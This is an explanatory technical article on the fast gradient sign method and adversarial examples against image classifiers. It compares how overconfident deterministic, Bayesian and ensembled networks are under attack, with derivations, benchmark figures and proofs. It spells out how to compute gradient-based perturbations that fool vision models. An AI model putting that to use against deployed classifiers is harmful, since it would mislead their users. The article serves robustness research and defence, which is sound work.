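# The Fast Gradient Sign Method and Overconfident Neural Networks: How Deterministic, Stochastic and Ensembled Models Compare

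## Background: classifiers, confidence and small hostile changes to inputs

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a way of making a neural network misclassify an input. It changes every number in the input by the same small amount, each in whichever direction raises the network's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The method needs only one gradient calculation, and on photographs the change can be too small for a person to see. The network is often confident in its wrong answer, giving it a probability well above 90%.

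Those confident errors are the reason for comparing different kinds of model. Bayesian neural networks and ensembles average the predictions of many networks instead of relying on one, so they should be less confident where those networks disagree. Researchers have reported opposite findings on whether this averaging helps against an attacker.

### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel for greyscale and three per pixel for colour, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The list passes through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values from the layer before by its weights, adds a constant and, in the most common design, replaces a negative result with zero, as Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) set out in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*. The last layer produces one number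 per class. These numbers are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying all three logits by five keeps the ranking the same but raises the top probability to 0.993. The overall scale of the logits therefore strongly affects the network's confidence without changing its decision.

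Training usually measures error with the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class $y$. In the first example the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Backpropagation computes the gradient of this loss with respect to every weight by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers. Training then moves the weights a small step against the gradient, and repeats this many thousands of times.

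The same calculation works for pixels. Hold the weights fixed, treat the image as the variable, and the backward pass gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter or darker. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out this input gradient, which rearranges into a sum over the wrong classes:

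$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,\nabla_x (z_k - z_y)$$

A step along the gradient pushes the correct logit down and the wrong ones up, with most weight on the wrong classes that already look likely. FGSM keeps only the sign of each component. When $p_y$ is very close to 1, however, all the terms are close to 0, and floating-point rounding can make the whole gradient exactly zero. The gradient then gives the attacker no direction, even if a small change to the input would cause an error. This is one form of gradient masking.

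### Confidence and calibration

Confidence here means the probability a model assigns to the class it predicts. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) defines a model as calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, 600 at confidence 0.95 and 400 at 0.70. If 540 of the first group and 280 of the second are correct, the accuracies are 0.90 and 0.70, so the classifier is overconfident by 0.05 in the first group and calibrated in the second. Its expected calibration error is the average of the two gaps, weighted by group size: $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.03$. This figure doesn't show whether the error comes from overconfidence or underconfidence. For two-class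 problems, *V-ECE* (2026) splits the calibration error into overconfident and underconfident parts that add up to the total.

Guo and colleagues measured a calibration error of 4.6% for a 110-layer ResNet, a standard image network, on a dataset with ten classes, and 16.5% on a harder one with a hundred. Their explanation is that a large network soon classifies nearly all its training images correctly, after which it can keep lowering the loss by raising its confidence. A simple fix called temperature scaling divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data. It reduced the 16.5% error to 1.3% without changing any predicted class.

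Overconfidence on ordinary data is common, but it depends on a network's design and training. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that recent designs such as ConvNeXt are underconfident on ordinary test images. ConvNeXt had a calibration error of 0.094 at 86.2% accuracy, and temperature scaling removed most of that error. As the researchers corrupted the images more heavily, the older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident, while the calibration error of the newer ones fell.

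Calibration is also averaged over ordinary test images. A network can be perfectly calibrated on those and still give 99% probability to a wrong class for an image an attacker has built. We can therefore infer very little from good calibration figures about how a network will respond to FGSM.

### Adversarial examples and how researchers measure them

An adversarial example is a valid image that a model misclassifies, even though it lies within a set distance of another image that the model classifies correctly. That distance is the perturbation budget, written ε. FGSM uses the max norm ($\ell_\infty$), which allows every input value to change at once, each by at most ε. The $\ell_1$ norm instead limits the sum of the absolute changes, and the $\ell_2$ norm limits their Euclidean length.

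Spammers had been disguising their messages for years before two 2013 papers showed how to use gradients to fool classifiers systematically. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that they later posted online, followed the gradient of a classifier's score until a handwritten 3 was classified as a 7 and malicious PDF files passed as harmless. Against a linear classifier, adding five to ten keywords to a file was almost always enough. They aimed for confident errors because a designer can catch an input that barely crosses the boundary by moving the threshold. The neural networks in their malware test resisted the attack at first, but only because their output was so flat that the gradient gave no useful direction. Adding a term that pulled the files towards known harmless ones solved this problem. Szegedy,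 Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". Changes too small to notice made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, label a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise more than ten times larger left half the digits correctly classified. Many of the altered digits also fooled other networks. With changes of 0.1, digits altered to fool one network caused 43% errors on a second network trained on entirely different images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

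The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as the perturbation budget. A white-box attack uses the complete model, including its weights and gradients. When the weights are random, *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) also lets the attacker sample them. A transfer attack computes the change on a substitute model and applies it to the target. Biggio and colleagues trained their substitutes on only 100 files and still evaded the target classifiers almost as often as with full knowledge.

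Robust accuracy is the share of attacked test inputs that the model still classifies correctly. It is always measured against a particular attack. If that attack fails on an image, another change within the budget may still succeed, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against every change within the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats every attack as a search for the highest loss within the budget. In this framing, FGSM uses a single step to estimate where that maximum is.

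The standard checks on that guess are two stronger attacks. One, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the image back within the perturbation budget whenever a step exceeds it. Attackers often run PGD from several random starting points because different starts can lead to different maxima of the loss.

AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, combines four attacks that need no tuning: two versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, a third gradient-based attack, and one that uses no gradients. On more than 50 published classifiers, the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack was almost always lower than the original papers reported, and for 13 of them the gap exceeded 10%.

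Most of the experiments use four collections of images.

| Dataset | Contents | Max-norm budget (pixels from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 28 × 28 greyscale, 10 classes | 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Items of clothing, 28 × 28 greyscale, 10 classes | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 × 32 colour, 10 classes | 8/255, about 0.03 |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 classes, about 1.3 million for training | 0.007 in the first FGSM demonstration |

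Feng and colleagues use the first three budgets because they are the most common in the literature and large enough to make standard networks fail completely. These budgets are conventions, and older papers use different ones. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed 0.25 on MNIST, where nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper and people read the altered digits easily. They allowed 0.1 on CIFAR-10, but they had rescaled the images first, so that budget is not directly comparable with 8/255.

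### One network or many

A deterministic network has one fixed set of weights and always gives the same output for the same image. A stochastic network randomly samples its weights, its internal activations or noise on the input when it predicts, so two runs on the same image can give different outputs.

A Bayesian neural network has a principled source for that randomness. It starts with a prior distribution over weights, $p(w)$, and Bayes' rule combines this with the training data $D$ into a posterior, $p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$, which favours weights that explain the data well. To predict, the model averages over the posterior, in practice with $M$ samples:

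$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m)$$

The sum on the right is the predictive mean. An ensemble uses the same sum, except that $w_1, \dots, w_M$ are the weights of networks trained separately, usually starting from different random initial weights.

Nobody can evaluate the integral exactly for a neural network, and three approximations recur in the attack literature:

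- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws weights by simulating a particle that slides over the surface of the posterior, and with enough time its samples follow the true posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, needed 512 specialised chips for it, because one sample can cost tens of thousands of passes through the training data.
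- Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often an independent bell curve for each weight, and adjusts it to fit as closely as it can. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced a version that runs on ordinary backpropagation.
- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at prediction time and averages the results of several passes. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, derived it as a form of approximate Bayesian inference that works on existing networks.

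The choice among these methods affects what an experiment can show. If a dropout network fails under attack, the cause may be its crude approximation to Bayesian inference. A failure of HMC is much harder to attribute to poor approximation, but HMC is practical only for fairly small networks. Izmailov and colleagues found that the predictions of ensembles, which many people class as non-Bayesian, were closer to HMC's than those of standard variational inference were.

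Averaging also makes it possible to separate two sources of doubt. Write $H$ for entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when the classes share it equally. Feng and colleagues use the standard decomposition, which for $M$ sampled networks with outputs $p_m$ and predictive mean $\bar{p}$ reads:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic uncertainty}}$$

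Data uncertainty is ambiguity within each network's own prediction, as with a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9. Epistemic uncertainty, the mutual information $I$ between the label and the weights, comes from disagreement among the networks. For example, if two networks both assign 50% probability to each of two classes, their mean prediction is 50–50 and all the uncertainty is in the data. If one network instead assigns 100% to the first class and the other assigns 100% to the second, the mean is still 50–50, but all the uncertainty is epistemic. A deterministic network has only one set of weights, so it has no epistemic term.

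Averaging the predictions of confident networks lowers confidence only when the networks disagree. Suppose an attacker changes an image and ten networks split five against five. The predictive mean drops to about 0.5, and a user can see that the prediction is unreliable. But if the change pushes all ten to the same wrong class at 0.98, the mean is also 0.98 and the epistemic term is close to zero. The transfer results of Szegedy and colleagues show that separately trained networks share some mistakes, so this second case is a real possibility. Averaging can still make attacks harder, because the attacker has to find one change that works on many networks at once, and a gradient taken from a single random draw may point the wrong way.

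High robust accuracy against FGSM could mean that averaging over many models prevents confident errors, or only that it makes those errors harder for a simple attack to find.

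## The fast gradient sign method and what it does to a single network

Resistance to FGSM is stronger evidence of robustness for a linear model, where the attack's single step finds the worst change within the size limit, than for a deep network. On a deep network, the step is an estimate from one gradient. It is usually good enough to cause an error, but worse changes often exist within the limit.

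### Deriving the step

Let $x$ be an image, $\eta$ the change an attacker adds to it, and $g = \nabla_x L(x)$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the input values. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, explain FGSM as a linearisation of the loss around the image. The attacker works with the first-order approximation instead of the true loss:

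$$L(x+\eta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\eta = L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\eta_i$$

The aim is to make this sum as large as possible while every $\eta_i$ stays between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Each term contains only one $\eta_i$, so the best choice for one input value doesn't depend on the others. Where $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $+\epsilon$, and where it is negative, $-\epsilon$. This gives the attack and the rise in loss that it predicts:

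$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad g\cdot\eta = \epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

Suppose an image has only three input values, the gradient of the loss is (0.8, −0.3, 0.1), and each value can change by at most 0.1. The method changes the values by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the predicted rise in loss is 0.12. The third value changes as much as the first, even though it has an eighth of the effect. The limit applies to each value separately, so leaving the third unchanged would not allow the others to change more.

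An $\ell_2$ budget limits the length of the whole change, and then it pays to concentrate on the values with steep gradients. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best direction is the gradient itself:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad g\cdot\eta = \epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_2$$

In the three-value example, this gives a change of about (0.093, −0.035, 0.012) and a predicted rise of 0.086. With an $\ell_1$ budget, the attacker uses the whole budget on the value with the steepest gradient, for a predicted rise of 0.08.

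The effect of a budget therefore depends on its norm. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) includes tests on a vision transformer, a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches, which had an accuracy of 97.28% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. One step with an $\ell_1$ budget of 8/255 changed a single input value and left the accuracy at 97.27%. FGSM with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 changed all 150,528 values of the enlarged images and reduced the accuracy to 22.58%.

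Taking the sign discards the size of the gradient, so a network can't weaken FGSM merely by having small gradients. A component of $10^{-20}$ moves its pixel as far as a component of 10 does, and the pixel stays put only if rounding turns the component into an exact zero. One consequence concerns calibration. Dividing all the logits of a two-class network by a constant, as temperature scaling does, leaves the FGSM step unchanged as long as nothing rounds to zero. Recalibrating such a network can make its errors on attacked images less confident, but it prevents none of them. (The formula that Papernot and colleagues print for FGSM omits the sign. Read literally, it describes a step proportional to the raw gradient, and $\epsilon$ would no longer cap the change to each pixel.)

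The attacked image must also be valid, so an attacker usually clips its values back to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping keeps the solution optimal for the linear approximation, because each pixel still moves in its best direction until it reaches the limit of the budget or of the valid range. But it can weaken the attack considerably on MNIST digits, whose pixels are almost all pure black or white. A fully black pixel can't get darker, so clipping cancels the change whenever the gradient points toward darker values.

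In the CleverHans library, clipping is off unless the user turns it on, so two experiments with the same $\epsilon$ may have used slightly different attacks. Papernot and colleagues ask researchers to state the attack, all its settings and the library version, because high accuracy might otherwise only reflect a badly implemented attack.

FGSM takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. PGD repeats both at every step. In the vision transformer test, FGSM took 0.51 seconds and five-step PGD took 2.09. FGSM's speed made it practical for Goodfellow and colleagues to generate new adversarial examples throughout training.

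### What ε measures

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 allows a change of eight levels. This budget is also common outside CIFAR-10. For example, *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) uses it for FGSM and for eight of the ten other attacks it runs. The MNIST budgets of 0.25 and 0.3 allow changes of about 64 and 77 levels, which would be very obvious on a photograph.

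The first ImageNet demonstration used a budget of 0.007 on GoogLeNet, an image network. On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, which is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rescaled CIFAR-10 images of 2014 had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the budget of 0.1 let each value move by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Rescaling can easily cause mistakes. Many ImageNet networks subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation of about 0.225. If an experimenter applies $\epsilon = 8/255$ after that division instead of before, the picture changes by less than two brightness levels, and the network will look much more robust than it is.

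### A worked example with 3,072 inputs

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values. Suppose a linear classifier whose weights have a mean absolute value of 0.05 computes one logit from them, $z = w\cdot x + b$, and gives class A the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. If it assigns an image of class A a logit of +2, it classifies the image correctly with 88% confidence.

FGSM darkens every value with a positive weight by 8/255 and brightens every value with a negative weight by the same amount. All 3,072 changes push the logit down, and together they move it by

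$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \frac{8}{255}\times 3072\times 0.05 \approx 4.8$$

The logit falls from +2 to about −2.8, and the classifier now gives the wrong class a probability of 94%. A budget of 3.3/255 would have been enough to bring the logit to zero, where the decision flips. The rest of the budget makes the classifier more confident in the wrong class than it had been in the right one.

Now suppose each value moves by the same 8/255 but up or down at random. Most of the changes cancel. If all the weights are equal in size, the logit moves by a typical amount (one standard deviation) of

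$$\frac{8}{255}\times 0.05\times\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.09$$

With random noise, the confidence stays between about 87% and 89%. If the weights follow a bell curve with the same mean size, the typical shift is slightly larger, at 0.11. FGSM and the noise change every value by the same amount, but in the equal-weight case FGSM's shift is about 55 times as large (the square root of 3,072). Random noise would need a shift of 23 standard deviations just to reach the decision boundary. A classifier can therefore pass any realistic test with random noise and still fail completely against FGSM.

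### Exact on a linear model, approximate on a deep one

The loss of the linear classifier is a curve, yet a single step along its gradient still finds the maximum. The image affects the loss only through the logit, and the loss rises steadily as the logit moves towards the wrong class. The worst image within the budget is therefore the one with the worst logit, and the logit is linear in the pixels. With $y = +1$ for class A and $y = -1$ for the other class, the highest loss anywhere within the budget is

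$$\log\!\left(1 + e^{-y(w\cdot x + b)\, +\, \epsilon\sum_i |w_i|}\right)$$

When the gradient has the same signs at every point, as it does for a logistic classifier, PGD would end up at the same image as FGSM. Accuracy under FGSM is then the true robust accuracy, not just an upper bound on it. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a logistic classifier that tells 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the ordinary digits and 99% of the attacked ones at a budget of 0.25.

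With more than two classes, FGSM can be inexact even for a linear model. A single change to the image usually can't line up with the weights of every wrong class at once, and the best direction depends on which wrong class the attacker reaches. The loss is still convex in the image, so FGSM raises it by at least the predicted amount.

Deep networks offer no such guarantee. Their gradient changes from place to place, because moving the image switches hidden units on and off. A small invented loss with two inputs shows how this defeats a single step:

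$$L(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.1\,x_2 - 1.1\,x_1 x_2$$

Suppose an attack starts at (0, 0) with a budget of 1. The gradient there is (1, 0.1), so FGSM raises both inputs to 1. By its linear approximation, the loss should rise by 1.1, but it doesn't rise at all. As $x_1$ increases, the slope in the direction of $x_2$ changes from +0.1 to −1, and the increase in $x_2$ cancels the gain from $x_1$. The best point is (1, −1), where the loss is 2. PGD with steps of 0.25 reverses the direction of $x_2$ at its second step, as soon as it recomputes the gradient, and reaches the best point after six steps.

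With a budget of 0.1 on the same function, FGSM achieves 0.099 of a possible 0.101. The linear part of the change grows in proportion to $\epsilon$ and the curved part in proportion to $\epsilon^2$, so curvature matters less as the step gets shorter. Real networks show the same pattern. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compares FGSM's changes with those of seven-step PGD. They are very similar at small budgets, but as the budget grows, FGSM's changes point in increasingly different directions from PGD's and raise the loss less.

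*Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50's accuracy was 81.48% on ordinary images, 17.09% after FGSM and 2.00% after ten-step PGD, with both attacks at the large budget of 0.1. At least 15 of every 100 images therefore withstood FGSM's single step but were misclassified after PGD with the same budget. An evaluation that used only FGSM would have overstated this network's robust accuracy by a factor of more than eight.

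Even on networks built to resist attack, where one might expect a single step to do better, a gap remains. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, measured it on 19 ImageNet networks with adversarial training, using 1,000 test images. These are their accuracies, in percent, for three of the networks:

| Network | Clean | FGSM, max norm 4/255 | 100-step PGD, same budget | AutoAttack, same budget | FGSM, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 100-step PGD, same budget |
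|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.0 | 44.5 | 38.7 | 34.1 | 59.7 | 58.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 63.9 | 61.7 | 60.1 | 75.0 | 74.7 |
| Swin-L | 79.7 | 65.9 | 63.9 | 62.3 | 75.4 | 75.3 |

The ResNet-50's accuracy is about ten percentage points higher under FGSM than under AutoAttack. For the two larger and more modern designs, the difference is less than four points. The gap between FGSM and PGD almost disappears under the $\ell_2$ budget. That budget is small, since changing every value of an ImageNet picture by 4/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 6, twelve times the budget. These figures fit the curvature explanation but don't isolate curvature as the cause, because the weaker $\ell_2$ attacks also cause fewer errors overall.

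PGD isn't always the stronger attack. One of the 19 networks, XCiT-L, had an accuracy of 55.7% under FGSM and 57.1% under PGD. Liu and colleagues started PGD from random noise, so it might not have passed through the image that FGSM found. Poor settings can also weaken PGD. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* gives it a budget of 0.1 but only five steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel at most 0.04 from its random starting point.

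### The first results, from 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues recorded how often their networks failed and how confident the wrong answers were. Most of their networks used maxout units, which compute several weighted sums and output the largest. The softmax classifier they tested had no hidden layer.

| Model | Data and ε | Error under FGSM | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST, 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
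| Maxout network | MNIST, 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout network, trained with random ±ε noise | MNIST, 0.25 | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout network, trained with uniform noise up to ε | MNIST, 0.25 | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Radial-basis network | MNIST, 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, 0.1 on rescaled data | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The maxout network made fewer errors than the simple classifier but was far more confident in them. Even if its confidence had been as low as possible on the few digits it still classified correctly, its average confidence on the attacked digits would have exceeded its accuracy by about 0.78. This gap is several times the calibration errors that Guo and colleagues measured on ordinary images.

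The two rows with noise show the results of training the network with random disturbances as large as the attack, to check whether it simply hadn't learned to ignore small disturbances. This training barely changed the result because, as in the linear example, random changes have an expected effect of zero on the logit. A noisy training image is therefore hardly more difficult than a clean one, and sometimes it is easier. Training on FGSM images helped much more.

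Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether a model would resist the attack if it had learned what digits look like as well as how to tell them apart. They used a type of deep Boltzmann machine, which learns the joint distribution of images and labels. Its error rate was 0.88% on ordinary digits and 97.5% under FGSM.

The radial-basis network is the exception in the table, and it matters for any comparison between single and averaged networks. A radial-basis unit compares the image with a stored template $\mu$, and its output falls off exponentially with the squared distance from that template:

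$$p = \exp\!\left(-(x-\mu)^\top B\,(x-\mu)\right)$$

Here $B$ is a positive-definite matrix that sets how quickly the output falls in each direction. A radial-basis unit becomes less confident as the image moves away from its template, whereas a linear unit becomes more confident the further an attacker pushes the image along its weights. The network misclassified more than half the attacked digits, but its mean confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the others in the table, because a softmax over ten classes always gives its top class at least 10%. Still, this single deterministic network had low confidence in its mistakes without any averaging.

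Radial-basis units tolerate very little variation in the image, so they generalise poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep versions and found that every model with enough radial-basis behaviour to resist the attack had a high error even on its training data. Their results show that a deterministic network can have low confidence when it is wrong, but they don't show that this is possible for an accurate network.

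### Current image classifiers

In the largest recent survey, *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 publicly available ImageNet models. They attacked each one with FGSM and with ten-step PGD at 8/255, divided the accuracy under each attack by the clean accuracy, and took the geometric mean of the two fractions. A model that keeps 10% of its accuracy under FGSM and 1% under PGD scores about 0.03. PGD usually reduces accuracy more than FGSM does, so the score is normally lower than the fraction of accuracy kept under FGSM, and a model with a low score can still be fairly accurate under FGSM.

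They found a mean score of 0.19 after leaving out the top and bottom tenth of the models. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 0.04 and the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.03. ViT-B/16, the best-known vision transformer, scored 0.18. EVA02-B/14, which ranked first overall across their nine measures of quality, had a clean accuracy of 88% and scored 0.21. Models trained on pairs of images and captions varied widely. Two sizes of CLIP, the best known of these, scored 0.03 and 0.32. Across the whole collection, more accurate models tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.44. Modern networks have therefore become somewhat harder to fool with these two attacks, but a typical one still loses most of its accuracy.

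The survey included nineteen network designs in two versions, one ordinary and one trained with a newer recipe that combines heavy image augmentation, a different training objective and 600 passes through the data. The ordinary versions averaged 0.12 and the newer ones 0.47, nearly as high as the 0.52 of a group of networks with adversarial training. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipe moves the decision boundaries further from the images. Part of the apparent improvement disappears under stronger attacks.

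Their own check with AutoAttack makes that hard to believe. The newer versions scored 0.05, against 0.03 for the ordinary ones, while the adversarially trained group scored 0.68. This is higher than the group's score under the two weaker attacks, so the AutoAttack runs probably allowed smaller changes to the image. If so, the newer versions failed even against smaller changes. Gradient masking explains this pattern better than a real increase in robustness does. The errors are still there, but FGSM and short runs of PGD miss them because the gradients are misleading.

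FGSM also gains little from a larger budget once it has caused most of its damage. The vision transformer that fell to 22.58% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 still had 12.67% at 64/255, compared with 10% for random guessing. At that size the change is plainly visible, and a single gradient calculated at the original image no longer reliably indicates how to change the pixels to increase the loss.

Most of these recent evaluations report only accuracy, so they provide little information about how confident today's networks are when FGSM fools them. The attack lowers the probability of the correct class and affects confidence in the wrong answer only indirectly. Even with ten or a thousand classes, the lost probability tends to collect on a few wrong ones rather than spread over many, because the gradient gives more weight to those that are already likely.

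*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) gives an example of how much the direction of a change matters. It shows two altered versions of a photograph of a Samoyed dog, both within a budget of 0.03. A pretrained ResNet-50 classified one as an Eskimo dog with 76% confidence. It classified the other correctly, but with only 2.3% confidence.

A network's calibration on ordinary images did not predict how well it withstood the attacks. Across the 326 models, Hesse and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.07 between calibration error and their attack score, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

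## Mathematical explanations of why one small step is enough

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at a single image, and in a deep network that slope can change with even a small change to the image. FGSM still fools deep networks with one straight step. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this works because the networks are close to linear over the distances an attack covers. Mathematicians have since proved a version of this claim for networks with random weights and parts of it for trained ones. But measurements on trained networks contradict the strictest form of the claim, and other researchers attribute the errors to the data or to the way networks store features.

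### Many tiny changes add up

If a linear model has $n$ inputs and its weights have an average magnitude of $m$, FGSM changes its output by $\epsilon m n$. The budget $\epsilon$ doesn't shrink as the image gets larger, so the total effect can grow with $n$ while each change stays too small to see. This is how the classifier with 3,072 inputs went from a correct answer to a confident wrong one. Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography" because a faint pattern that matches the weights can outweigh much stronger patterns that don't.

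Designers deliberately keep deep networks close to linear. Training passes a gradient backwards through every layer, and a unit whose output has levelled off passes back almost nothing. The ReLU, a common unit that replaces negative values with zero, therefore leaves positive values unchanged, and maxout units also consist of linear pieces. In a well-tuned network, even S-shaped units operate mostly on the steep, nearly straight part of their curve. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that this near-linearity makes networks easy to fool as well as easy to train.

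"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" moves a handwritten 4 along the FGSM direction and plots the ten logits against $\epsilon$. The logits followed nearly straight lines with a few kinks, and the wrong classification persisted over a wide range of $\epsilon$. This is consistent with the idea that any large enough change pointing roughly along the gradient produces an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets scattered throughout image space, like the rational numbers among the reals.

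### Why the wrong answer is confident

With two classes and a nearly linear network, the confidence after the attack follows from two numbers. Let $a$ be the lead of the correct logit over the wrong one, and let $S$ be the sum of the absolute slopes of that lead with respect to the pixels. FGSM reduces the lead to $a - \epsilon S$, so the probability of the wrong class becomes

$$p_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,a-\epsilon S}}$$

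The decision flips at $\epsilon^* = a/S$, where both classes have a probability of 50%. At $2\epsilon^*$, the network is as confident in the wrong class as it originally was in the right one. For example, a network that starts out 95% confident in the right class is 95% confident in the wrong class at $2\epsilon^*$ and 99.7% confident in it at $3\epsilon^*$.

FGSM always takes the full step, even when a shorter one would have caused the error. The threshold $\epsilon^*$ also differs from image to image, so a step large enough to change the predicted class of the most resistant images moves the others far past the decision boundary. An attack that stopped as soon as the class changed would leave the top two classes with nearly equal probabilities.

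The softmax probabilities depend only on the logits, not on how far the image is from the training data. A confident error therefore doesn't require an unusual-looking image. (Confidence far from the data has a related cause, which needs its own treatment.)

### Proofs for networks with random weights

The theorems below concern untrained networks, whose random weights make them much easier to analyse. Each network has a single output $f(x)$, whose sign gives the class. The size of a change to the input is its $\ell_2$ norm, and the steps follow the gradient itself rather than its sign. For a random linear function, a sign step has to be only about 1.25 times as long to have the same effect.

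A linear function shows the main idea. Suppose $x$ has $d$ entries of size about 1, so its length is about $\sqrt d$, and let $f(x) = w\cdot x$, where $w$ has length 1 and points in a random direction. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given $x$, so $f(x)$ is only about 1 in size, although it could be as large as $\sqrt d$. Moving $x$ a distance of 1 along $w$, in either direction, changes $f(x)$ by 1, so a step of roughly that length is enough to flip the sign. This step is about $1/\sqrt d$ of the length of $x$, which is 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26% for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values.

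For a nonlinear network, the error of the linear prediction depends on how much the gradient changes over the step:

$$\bigl|f(x+u) - f(x) - u\cdot\nabla f(x)\bigr| \;\le\; \lVert u\rVert \max_{\lVert v\rVert \le \lVert u\rVert} \lVert \nabla f(x+v) - \nabla f(x)\rVert$$

It is therefore enough to prove that the output is small, the gradient is not small, and the gradient stays nearly constant over the distance needed.

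Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. The gradient of a ReLU network is a product of its weight matrices, with zeros in the columns that belong to inactive units. If a random matrix has far more columns than rows, its smallest singular value stays well above zero even after many columns are zeroed, so the gradient can't vanish anywhere near $x$. Following the gradient downhill in very small steps therefore flips the sign of the network's output within a distance of about $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt d$, up to a logarithmic factor.

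Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one step suffices when the network has a single hidden layer of $k$ units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\psi(w_j\cdot x)$$

Each $a_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, the $w_j$ are random vectors of length about 1, and $\psi$ is the activation function. The output and the length of the gradient are both about 1. For smooth activations, the curvature is only about $1/\sqrt d$, so the gradient hardly changes until the image has moved a distance comparable to the image's own length. A step of length about 1 is much shorter than that. ReLU units have kinks instead of curvature, so for them the proof bounds how many units switch on or off during the step.

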